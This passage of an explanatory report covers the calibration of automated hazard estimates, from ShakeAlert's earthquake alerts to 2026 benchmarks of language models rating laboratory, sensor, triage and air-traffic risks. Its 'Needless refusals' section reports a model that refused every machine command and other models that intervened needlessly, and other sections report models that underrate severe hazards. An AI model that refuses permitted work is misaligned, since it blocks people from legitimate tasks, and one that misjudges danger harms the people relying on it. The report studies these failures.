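Participants in these experiments also decided alone, whereas people in a building can see what others are doing. If a few colleagues leave immediately, others will probably follow, even if they think the alarm is false. But the whole room may stay if everyone waits for somebody else to move.

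## Earthquake early warning: checking automated estimates against outcomes

A chemist whose gas alarms have all been false can't tell whether the detector overestimates the risk or real leaks are just rare. A long record of estimates and outcomes could settle the question, but few laboratories have one. Earthquake early warning systems have such records, and like laboratory controllers, they act within seconds on a few sensor readings. Taking cover doesn't change how hard the ground shakes, so researchers can compare each prediction with the shaking that followed.

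ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, tends to overestimate magnitudes, but its predictions of shaking are about right on average. Most of its unneeded alerts probably come from thresholds deliberately set low.

### From the first waves to an alert

An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak P-wave and a slower, stronger S-wave. ShakeAlert tries to detect the P-wave and warn people before the S-wave arrives. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it does this with data from about 1,400 seismic stations.

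Once at least four stations have picked up a P-wave, an algorithm called EPIC estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude from the first few seconds of data. A second algorithm, FinDer, follows the rupture as it spreads along the fault. In the largest earthquakes, a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. The system combines these estimates and uses equations fitted to past earthquakes to predict the shaking at each place from magnitude and distance. If the results exceed fixed thresholds, the system publishes an alert. In areas with many stations, it usually does so four to six seconds after the earthquake starts.

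Nobody approves the alert before it goes out, because there isn't time. Licensed companies pass it on to phones or use it to trigger machines directly, for instance to slow a train. Japan's Shinkansen high-speed railway has its own warning algorithm. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* reports that a faster way of estimating magnitude cut that algorithm's missed warnings by about 21 per cent on recorded earthquakes.

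ShakeAlert predicts shaking on the Modified Mercalli intensity scale, where 4 is light and 6 is strong. The government's Wireless Emergency Alerts go to areas with a predicted intensity of 4 or more, if the estimated magnitude is at least 5. The phone app MyShake uses thresholds of intensity 3 and magnitude 4.5.

How much warning people get depends mostly on their distance from the earthquake. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* uses an S-wave speed of about 3.5 km a second, at which the waves take about 29 seconds to travel 100 km. If ShakeAlert publishes an alert after 5 seconds and delivery takes another 5, people at that distance have about 19 seconds. People at 30 km get no warning, because the S-waves arrive after 9 seconds. McGuire and colleagues allow 5 to 15 seconds for someone to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

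Slow delivery can easily use up the warning time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, wireless alerts often took more than five seconds or failed to arrive, while phone apps were faster.

### Detections and magnitude errors

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that ShakeAlert detected 95 events from October 2019 to September 2023 that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts. Real earthquakes caused 94 of them. Seven counted as false under the system's own definition, but six of those were real earthquakes that it located badly. ShakeAlert failed to detect four earthquakes and placed three others more than 100 km from their true locations, which Lux and colleagues also count as misses. The Congressional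 Research Service counts 12 missed earthquakes over the same period, so the number evidently depends on the definition of a miss.

This is a very good record of telling earthquakes from noise, but it doesn't show whether the magnitude estimates were accurate. McGuire and colleagues report that ShakeAlert's highest magnitude estimate for Californian earthquakes between January 2022 and February 2024 was typically 0.4 units too high. The highest estimate matters most because it determines how far the alert spreads.

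Much of this bias comes from a change meant to correct underestimates. In 2019, ShakeAlert underestimated a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, by 0.8 units. As a result, it underpredicted the shaking in Los Angeles County, where public alerts were warranted, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence* (2020). Engineers then changed EPIC to give more weight to the stations that had recorded the P-wave longest. This lets the magnitude estimate grow faster in a large earthquake, but one station with an unusually strong reading can now push the estimate too high.

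McGuire and colleagues have not explicitly corrected the bias, because it compensates for alert rules that would otherwise warn people near a large earthquake too late. In effect, ShakeAlert adds caution twice, through a low threshold and an inflated estimate. The researchers would prefer the extra alerts near the epicentre to be a deliberate choice.

For now, a rule called the Alert Pause limits the effect of early overestimates. It holds back alerts beyond 100 km until five seconds after the first alert, by which time the estimate has usually improved. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.4. Five seconds later it was 5.5, which was correct, and the pause had spared people in Sacramento an unnecessary alert.

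On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, triggered phone alerts around Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away, because the initial estimate was too high. Palma (2026) reports in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* that Christie Rowe, who directs Nevada's seismological laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

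### An alert without an earthquake

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to a letter to USGS from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). After the alert went out, staff on watch checked the data and removed the event from the USGS website, a USGS scientist explains in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

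USGS confirmed the error and gave a preliminary explanation in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The system had misinterpreted data from five stations. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they weren't enough.

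A single fault produced three of the false readings, so one more was enough to reach the minimum of four stations. This was a common-cause failure, like dirt blocking all three sensors in a chemical plant.

The false alert is therefore evidence of weak safeguards, not of a tendency to exaggerate real earthquakes. ShakeAlert had detected a nonexistent earthquake before, in one of the 95 events that Lux and colleagues examined.

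### Why low thresholds catch more damaging shaking

An earthquake early warning system would send many unneeded alerts even if it knew each earthquake's final magnitude and location the moment it began. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) considers such a system. The system still couldn't predict the shaking exactly, because shaking varies around the expected value by a factor of about two, even for the same magnitude and distance.

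They simulated 10 million earthquakes and drew the actual shaking for each one from this spread. Their example user suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20 per cent of gravity. Alerting this user whenever the expected shaking is above that level, which means whenever damage is at least 50 per cent likely, catches only 28 per cent of the damaging earthquakes.

The reason is that small earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are about ten times as frequent but still produce half the shaking. For every earthquake with expected shaking of exactly 20 per cent of gravity, there are about ten at the same distance with expected shaking of 10 per cent. The larger one has a 50 per cent chance of causing damage. Each smaller one has a 16 per cent chance, so the ten cause 1.6 damaging events on average, and the obvious rule misses all of them.

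The best threshold depends on r, the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the protective action. Minson and colleagues' formula for the share of losses that the warnings save amounts to

saving = caught × (1 − 1 / (r × correct))

where "caught" is the share of damaging earthquakes that get an alert and "correct" is the share of alerts followed by damage. The table applies it to their results. (The 84 per cent is worked back from the saving they report.)

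| Alert when damage is at least this likely | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

Someone who only has to crouch under a desk has a large r and should accept alerts that are false four times out of five. A printer loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam, so r is 5. Thresholds low enough to produce that many false alerts would lose the printer nearly all the benefit. The rule from weather forecasting would put the printer's threshold at 20 per cent. Minson and colleagues doubt that warnings suit nuclear reactors, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

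The simulated system isn't overcautious even when 70 per cent of its alerts are false, because the researchers drew the outcomes from the same distribution it uses.

ShakeAlert's real software benefits from lower thresholds too, but only up to a point. McGuire and colleagues replayed recorded earthquakes and counted the places with strong shaking that would have had at least ten seconds' warning, ignoring delays in transmission and delivery:

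| Alert where predicted intensity is at least | US West Coast | Japan, earthquakes on land | Japan, subduction zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 32% | 55% | 89% |
| 3 | 35% | 55% | 93% |

Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 more than doubles the share on the West Coast. Lowering it again to 3 adds little, although the alert then covers three to five times the area.

A system can raise a score like this by alerting everyone, so USGS also tracks how many of the alerted places get ten seconds' warning before shaking reaches various levels. At the threshold for wireless alerts, only about 5 per cent of the alerted places on the West Coast got that much warning before shaking reached intensity 5. The rest either never shook that hard or had less warning.

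It's less clear how many unneeded alerts people will tolerate. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) says researchers are only beginning to understand how people respond, and argues for alerting only when the benefits outweigh the risks. People can hurt themselves while rushing to take cover, but *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* estimates that injuries from hasty alerts cost much less than injuries from delayed ones. As a compromise, McGuire and colleagues suggest keeping the low intensity limit but ignoring earthquakes below about magnitude 5.5. In their tests, this would do little harm to warnings of large earthquakes.

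### Measuring calibration

The direct way to find out whether a controller exaggerates is to compare its stated probabilities with what happened. Suppose that a controller states the probability that a leak will reach a harmful concentration, and that its record over 200 leaks looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stated probability | Leaks | Reached a harmful concentration | Observed frequency |
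|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated controller's points lie on the diagonal. All four points lie below it, so the controller is overcautious. Points above the diagonal would mean that it underestimated the danger. The bottom row's point is weak evidence by itself because it is based on only ten leaks. If the true probability were 80 per cent, six or fewer of the ten would still become harmful about 12 per cent of the time.

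The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of events in each row:

0.50 × 0.03 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.085

The controller's probabilities are off by 8.5 percentage points on average. This average ignores the direction of each gap, so a controller that underestimated by the same amounts would get the same score. The stated probabilities add up to 40 expected harmful leaks, but only 23 occurred, so the controller overestimated the risk overall.

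The Brier score instead squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome for each event, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. If the controller gave a leak a 20 per cent chance of harm, that leak adds 0.8² = 0.64 if it was harmful and 0.2² = 0.04 if it was harmless. The four rows contribute 2.05, 6.00, 7.50 and 2.80, for a total of 18.35, or 0.092 per leak. Stating the observed frequencies would have given the controller a score of 0.080. Miscalibration accounts for the difference, which is 0.011 when calculated from the unrounded scores.

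A controller that gave every leak a probability of 11.5 per cent, the overall frequency, would have a calibration error of zero but would be useless for telling dangerous leaks from trivial ones. Its Brier score would be 0.102, worse than the overcautious controller's 0.092. Exaggerated estimates that rank leaks correctly by risk can therefore be more useful than calibrated estimates that don't.

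Calibration error and the Brier score can both make a controller look too good when danger is rare. If a leak is present on 1 check in 10,000 and a controller always says 1 per cent, it overstates the risk a hundredfold. But its calibration error is only about 0.01 and its Brier score 0.0002, both close to the perfect score of 0. For rare events, the ratio of predicted to actual cases is a much better guide.

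ShakeAlert publishes an expected intensity instead of a probability, but McGuire and colleagues make a similar comparison. Across their replays, the median error in predicted intensity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.75 intensity units. This is consistent with magnitude estimates that are 0.4 units too high, because an error of that size increases the expected shaking by only about a third.

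But the predictions were too low for the West Coast sites with the strongest shaking. Some of that is probably a selection effect, since shaking at sites chosen because they shook unusually hard will tend to exceed even a perfectly calibrated prediction. Comparisons should therefore group events by predicted shaking. The replays also used the highest prediction for each site, even if it came too late to help, so they measure accuracy but not usefulness.

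### How many uneventful alarms are enough

If each event has probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless events in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough to bring that chance below 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

It therefore takes about 3,000 comparable events without harm, which is roughly 3 divided by the risk of 1 in 1,000. If one event does cause harm, the number needed rises to about 4,700. A laboratory with two alarms a year would need 1,500 years to collect 3,000 events, and 100 such laboratories together would need 15 years.

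A few dozen uneventful alarms could show that a controller is badly overcautious, but they would not come close to showing that its alarms are safe to ignore. If a controller estimates a 10 per cent risk of harm at every alarm, 29 alarms without harm are enough to reject that figure at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent.

These numbers apply only if the events are independent and carry the same risk. Laboratory leaks seldom meet those conditions, since they involve different gases, rooms and equipment. Thirty small solvent leaks provide very little evidence about the risk from a fluorine cylinder. Repeated alarms from one bad valve hardly count as more than one event.

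### When the evacuation hides the answer

Once people have left, nobody finds out how many would have been hurt if they had stayed, so an evacuation that saved several lives can look just like a false alarm.

Suppose a controller estimates that each of 100 leaks has a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone if everyone stays. Everyone leaves each time, which removes 99 per cent of the risk. The chance that no leak injures anyone is then 90 per cent if the estimates are accurate and 99 per cent if they are ten times too high, so a record without injuries would barely help to distinguish the two cases. Had everyone stayed, the chance of no injuries would have been almost zero if the estimates were accurate and 37 per cent if they were ten times too high.

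Looking only at occasions when people stayed doesn't solve the problem, because the controller's risk estimate was low in most of them, and those cases can't test its high estimates. People who stay despite an alarm may also have information that the controller lacks, for example that a colleague is changing a cylinder. No responsible laboratory would test the estimates by keeping people in the room at random.

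Predictions of earthquake casualties are hard to check because people who take cover avoid injuries. ShakeAlert's record is informative only because the system predicts shaking, which taking cover doesn't change.

### What laboratories can check instead

A laboratory can likewise score a controller's predictions of the hazard instead of its predictions of casualties. When the alarm sounds, the controller would record a prediction, such as a 20 per cent chance that the gas concentration at the benches will exceed a given level within ten minutes. The sensors would keep measuring after everyone had left, so the laboratory could check the prediction. This works for evacuations, which barely affect the gas, but less well for shutdowns, because closing the valve stops the predicted leak. After a shutdown, the laboratory could instead score the controller's estimate of how much gas had escaped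 before the valve closed.

A sensor in the exhaust duct doesn't measure the concentration someone at a bench would breathe, and even a thousand readings from one leak describe only that leak. Accurate predictions of concentration can still lead to poor casualty estimates, because a dose-response function as steep as chlorine's magnifies small errors and may itself be wrong.

Near misses can add realistic cases. After a leak in an empty room, investigators could work out how many people it would have hurt on a working day. The gas and equipment would be real, but investigators would have to calculate the injuries, probably with the same dose-response function as the controller. If that function overstated the harm, both estimates would be too high and would appear to agree. The investigators should at least finish their reconstruction before they see the controller's estimate. Staff are also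 more likely to report dramatic leaks, which would make leaks in general look more dangerous than they are.

Simulations can produce any number of emergencies, but their value depends on the measurements behind them. Minson and colleagues based their simulated shaking on a large database of real recordings. Few laboratory gases have a comparable database. Replaying real sensor data through new software is more trustworthy, although it can leave out important failures. McGuire and colleagues assumed in their replays that data arrived normally, so the replays couldn't have revealed the communications fault behind the Nevada alert.

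Deliberate releases would come closest to the conditions that make earthquakes so useful for checking estimates. A safety team could release a harmless tracer gas in an empty laboratory many times, with the doors open or closed and the fans on or off, and compare the measured concentrations with the controller's predictions. About 30 releases could show that the controller grossly overestimates concentrations. They wouldn't test the dose-response function or how quickly people leave. The tracer would also need a density similar to the dangerous gas's, and surfaces would need to absorb both gases about as readily.

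## Language models judging laboratory hazards

A tracer gas can test whether a controller predicts where a leak will spread, but not whether the controller notices that a robot is about to heat the wrong beaker. Automated laboratories are beginning to leave that second kind of judgement to language models. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that is replacing fixed scripts, in which a slower system studies the scene and plans the steps of an experiment, and a faster one moves the robot. In this design, the robot carries out the plan even if it is dangerous.

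The harm from a bad judgement depends on what the model controls. A chemist can overrule a model that only gives advice. Fixed interlocks, such as the safety system in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, can limit a model that runs equipment. But interlocks respond only to what their sensors measure, so a gas shut-off won't stop a robot from mixing two incompatible liquids.

Language models both underestimated and overestimated risk in tests published in 2026, though a safety engineer might expect them to be overcautious because their developers train them to avoid causing harm. Many models rated severe laboratory hazards too low, while others overestimated the danger when assessing patients or radio messages. One model switched from mostly underestimating risk to mostly overestimating it when researchers changed its instructions.

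### Severe hazards in LABSHIELD

LABSHIELD is a set of 164 laboratory tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. A robot photographed each scene with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. Experts wrote the first tasks from the American safety rules for laboratories, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote more in the same style, and the researchers selected a balanced set. Each task has one of four safety levels:

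| Level | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Carry on |
| Low risk | Check the situation or correct itself |
| Moderate risk | Stop and alert a person |
| High risk | Refuse the task |

In an invented example, someone tells the robot to heat a beaker of water. It should normally do so, but not if an open bottle beside the hotplate carries the symbol for a flammable liquid. The model has to spot the symbol, work out that the vapour could ignite, and change the plan. LABSHIELD scores these abilities separately by comparing the model's list of unsafe factors, its account of the hazard and its planned actions with those of human annotators. It also includes multiple-choice questions about the scenes.

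Sun and colleagues tested more than 30 models that accept both images and text. These are some of the results for the moderate-risk and high-risk tasks:

| | Rated correctly | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| People trained in the field | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 72.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| o3 | 54.3% | 45.7% |
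| RoboBrain2.0-32b, a model built for robots | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.9% | 97.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro underestimated hazards least often in the main results, but still did so about four times as often as humans. Half of the models in those results rated at least half of the severe hazards too low.

The ranking among the better models means little. Most of the percentages are consistent with a set of about 70 severe tasks, so Gemini-3-Pro rated only five more of them correctly than GPT-4o did, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the models and the people is too large to be chance, but the people may have had an advantage because annotators with similar training wrote the reference answers.

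Knowing the rules did not ensure that a model judged hazards correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of the models in the main results, 78.5 per cent, but rated almost half of the severe hazards too low. Sun and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering underestimate hazards less. Their figures support this only weakly, because o3 reasons this way and did much worse than GPT-4o, which does not.

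Some of the errors came from poor visual perception. The models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and overlooked transparent glassware, which often holds the dangerous liquid in a laboratory. A model that misses a flask will rate the scene as safe, no matter how cautious its training has made it. Models that identified more of the unsafe factors also rated severe hazards more accurately. Sharper images helped too, and close-up images from the wrist cameras revealed more than distant ones.

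For every ten unsafe factors on the annotators' lists, GPT-5.2 found about seven, but it also named roughly ten that weren't on the lists. Some of these may have been real hazards that the annotators left out. Still, the model produced far more warnings than the experts while rating a third of the severe hazards too low. A chemist reading its answers might think it overcautious because its lists were long, and miss that it had told the robot to carry on.

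LABSHIELD is much better at detecting when models underrate hazards than when they overrate them. A model that called every scene high-risk would never rate a hazard too low, but it would also refuse harmless tasks such as heating a beaker of water. The benchmark includes such tasks, but its main results do not report how often models overrate their risk. The results therefore show that these models miss severe hazards, but not that they underestimate risk in general.

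The newest models in those results include GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, but not Claude Sonnet-5, which avoided every trip in Alhazmi's plant. Claude Sonnet-5 might be better or worse at spotting glassware in a photograph than at reading process data.

### Several raised readings at once

A controller that reads gas sensors needs to combine numbers, but it doesn't need to recognise a flask. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested five models (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B) on 60 written scenarios with readings and limits for gases, dust, heat, noise and vibration.

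In 20 scenarios, a single reading was over its limit by 1 to 400 per cent. All five models nearly always recognised this, scoring between 0.975 and 1 out of 1. But a fixed trip already detects such readings, and engineers can calculate how often it will fail.

In another 20 scenarios, several readings were high but none was over its limit. Occupational hygienists have a formula for combined exposure to substances with similar effects on the body:

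E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

C is the concentration of each substance and L is its limit. A total above 1 is a cause for concern even if every substance is within its own limit. One of Iqbal's examples works out like this:

| | Reading | Limit | Reading ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 56 ppm | 70 ppm | 0.80 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1,640 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 0.82 |
| Fine particles | 44 µg/m³ | 55 µg/m³ | 0.80 |
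| Organic vapours | 810 ppb | 1,000 ppb | 0.81 |
| Total | | | 3.23 |

The expected answer was to ventilate the room or investigate. According to Iqbal, the models instead checked the sensor readings one by one, found each within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

The scores support a weaker conclusion than Iqbal draws. When asked whether the situation called for precautions, the models scored between 0 and 0.21 if several readings were raised, and about as low, 0.02 to 0.24, if one reading was clearly over its limit. Iqbal acknowledges that the marking was too strict, because it often gave no credit when a model put its verdict and its reasons in separate sentences. The models also scored below 0.3 for comparing individual readings with their limits in the multi-sensor scenarios, although Iqbal reports that they did this correctly. Such low scores for correct answers suggest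 a fault in the marking program, even though Iqbal checked 30 responses by hand.

The scores for recommended actions are more informative:

| | One reading over its limit | Several raised readings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Kimi | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recommended suitable actions for a single high reading but seldom did for several moderate ones, which is good evidence that it has a specific problem with combined readings. DeepSeek often recommended suitable actions in both cases, so the claim that every model failed to give a warning is too strong. Kimi and Llama did so badly in both cases that their results provide little evidence about combined readings in particular.

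The models may also have missed less danger than the example suggests. Its four substances harm people in different ways, so adding up their ratios probably exaggerates the risk. Iqbal describes 70 ppm of carbon monoxide as immediately dangerous to life or health, but the Dutch institute NIPV puts the life-threatening concentration over half an hour at 1,400 ppm at least. Opening a window at 56 ppm is sensible, but a casualty estimate of zero for the next few minutes would probably be right. The benchmark tests whether models follow precautionary practice, not whether they underestimate injuries.

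A laboratory can easily avoid the problem by calculating the total in ordinary software and giving the model the result, as Iqbal also suggests. The format of the readings can also affect accuracy. ChatGPT-4o compared readings with limits less accurately from a table, the obvious format for sensor data, than from sentences. The newest model that Iqbal names among those tested is Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the models that a laboratory would buy today.

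### Emergency patients rated too urgent

The clearest example of caution comes from medicine. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a five-level scale to rate how urgently emergency patients need care. Its developers ran MedGemma 27B, a medical language model from Google, on 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook.

The model chose the right level in 56 cases, rated 42 patients too urgent and rated 2 not urgent enough. Its accuracy was close to the 59 per cent that an earlier study found for people, so the more notable result is that nearly all its errors overstated the urgency.

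The developers deliberately tuned the model towards caution because missing a dying patient is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The result therefore shows that developers can push a model's errors in one direction, but not which way an untuned model would err. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data, and tidy written cases are easier to judge than patients in a crowded emergency department.

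Besides leading to extra tests, rating patients too urgent can change the order in which they are treated. If the model moved every patient up one level, the order would stay the same, just as Safe Step would choose the same exit if it tripled the smoke dose on every route. But if it moves up 42 patients out of 100, some of them will delay people who are sicker. Similarly, a controller that exaggerated only some chemical leaks would send a fire crew to the wrong laboratory first.

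### Risk levels in air traffic control

Pilots repeat air-traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could judge how dangerous an error in this readback would be. Laboratories have no comparable test that counts both kinds of error on one scale.

The researchers wrote 1,000 readbacks: 300 correct, 300 with a high-risk error, 300 with a critical error and 100 with an extreme error. A pilot cleared to climb to 25,000 feet makes a high-risk error by leaving out when to begin the climb, a critical error by reading back 35,000 feet, and an extreme error by getting two or more vital details wrong. The researchers based these categories partly on how serious 40 air-traffic controllers from China, Singapore and India rated different mistakes.

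The last column below is whatever remains after subtracting the other two from 100 per cent, so it may include a few unusable answers. Some of the models also did the test with a fuller prompt that contained rules and worked examples:

| | Right level | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.6% | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| with fuller prompt | 87.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| qwen-plus | 53.0% | 4.9% | 42.1% |
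| with fuller prompt | 64.0% | 2.3% | 33.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 48.5% | 45.9% | 5.6% |
| with fuller prompt | 54.0% | 4.9% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 3.1% | 72.5% |

Qwen-plus seldom rated an error too low, but it was right only 53 per cent of the time because it rated so many too high. Llama-3.1-8B rated errors too low even less often, but it was right less often than a program that always answered "critical", which would be right 30 per cent of the time.

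With the short prompt, gpt-4o-mini underestimated nearly half of the readbacks, usually by one level. With the fuller prompt, it underestimated 5 per cent and overestimated about 41 per cent, while its accuracy rose by less than 6 percentage points. In signal detection terms, the fuller prompt shifted the model's criterion a long way but improved its sensitivity only slightly. Calling such a model cautious or reckless therefore makes little sense without specifying the prompt.

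Both kinds of error fell for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it did improve at the task itself. The same prompt can therefore give one model useful information but mostly make another more cautious, so a laboratory would have to test its own combination of model and prompt.

In this test, 70 per cent of the readbacks contained an error, whereas most real ones are presumably correct. Chang and colleagues warn against using the test to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic. The test also leaves out the strongest models in their study. GPT-5.4 was tested separately on extracting information from instructions, but the published results don't include its risk ratings.

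### Training on defined levels

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, raised accuracy much more than a better prompt did. Chang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,853 further readbacks labelled with the same risk levels. During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a measure of its errors called the loss. The researchers used a weighted average:

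loss = Σ (αᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σ αᵢ

Each error is the model's loss on one part of the answer, and α is the weight given to that error. The weights were larger for the risk level, the type of mistake and the more severe examples, so errors on these added more to the total loss.

| | Right level, before and after | Too low, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-4b | 33.0% → 93.0% | 24.0% → 6.0% |
| qwen3-8b | 38.2% → 90.6% | 15.7% → 8.3% |
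| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% → 93.6% | 3.1% → 8.0% |

(The two final figures for Llama add up to 101.6 per cent, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the overestimates. Afterwards, qwen3-4b still got 7 per cent of its ratings wrong, and about six-sevenths of those were too low. For Llama, the published figures imply that underestimates became more common, because it initially rated almost everything too high.

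The most accurate model isn't always the safest. Compared with qwen-plus on the fuller prompt, the fine-tuned qwen3-4b made 3.7 more underestimates per 100 readbacks and 32.7 fewer overestimates. Qwen-plus is therefore the better choice if an underestimate does more than about nine times as much harm as an overestimate. For gas leaks, the ratio in the earlier worked example was 500, so qwen-plus would be by far the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Keeping the fine-tuned model and acting at a lower threshold would be better still, but that requires a probability for each level, not just a label.

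The gains might be smaller in a laboratory. The researchers made the training and test readbacks by the same method, so the models could learn that method's patterns. The models also still mishandled conditions, treating "after passing RIVER" as a detail when it determines whether a climb is safe. Laboratory instructions contain many such conditions, for example to open a valve only after the purge has finished.

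Laboratories could write a similar training set, because rules such as Georgia Tech's already define levels of alarm and the response to each. Definitions help even without training. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from LABSHIELD's prompts, both models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet, did substantially worse on safety. But a model trained on agreed levels learns to apply that classification, so if the people who wrote it exaggerated the danger of a gas, the model will learn the exaggeration.

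### Needless refusals

A fair test of overcaution in laboratories would mix safe and dangerous requests in realistic proportions and count how often the model refuses safe requests or evacuates people unnecessarily. LABSHIELD already contains harmless tasks that could form part of this test.

The closest results come from industrial machines and plants. One of the models Taukoor and colleagues tested refused every machine command when it had no information about the machine's state, and the models in Alhazmi's simulated plant often intervened when nothing was wrong. These results suggest models may act too readily when they lack evidence or have an action available. Neither study involved an order to evacuate, which interrupts everyone's work and could send people through the gas.

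False refusals would disrupt work more when nearly all requests are safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory robot gets 1,000 requests a week, of which 2 are dangerous. A model that wrongly refused 5 per cent of safe requests would stop work about 50 times a week. The staff would soon look for a way to switch it off, as plant operators do with safety systems that keep shutting equipment down needlessly. The same model would look excellent on a benchmark in which half of the tasks are dangerous.

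### Panels of simulated experts

So far the models have chosen from a few levels. A casualty estimate needs a number, and here the published results look much better. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted a method that committees of experts have used since the 1950s to estimate things that nobody can measure directly. The steps are:

1. The researchers give a language model the evidence and a question, along with a persona such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They do this for five personas.
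2. Each persona independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. Another instance of the model summarises the estimates and the main arguments without attributing them to anybody.
4. The personas read the summary and revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the results.

Lorenz and Fritz checked calibration with three cybersecurity benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding software flaws. They hid one result, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing success rate. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed values, was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Typical errors on individual estimates were larger, 4.5 to 6.1 points, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out in the calibration error. Using the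 other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

These results are good, but they are weak evidence of how well a model can estimate casualties. The panel could compare the missing agent with many similar ones, whereas few laboratories could show a model 20 documented leaks of the same gas in similar rooms. The panel also relied heavily on knowing which agents it was comparing. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true values fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the benchmarks.

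On one benchmark, the panel was also least accurate at the top of the range, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. A severe leak is likely to be a similarly extreme case.

Even the smallest calibration error is too large for decisions about rare events. If the threshold for evacuating is a 0.2 per cent risk, an error of 1.6 percentage points is eight times the threshold. The same error is harmless when estimating success rates on a benchmark, which are often tens of per cent.

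Lorenz and Fritz ran this test with a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show that discussion between the personas improves calibration. They used two rounds when they repeated studies of human experts, and discussion cut the average difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. However, estimates from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model may therefore share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Using several different models would be a better check.

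The ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Even if a controller planned for the top of a range, the true value could be higher.

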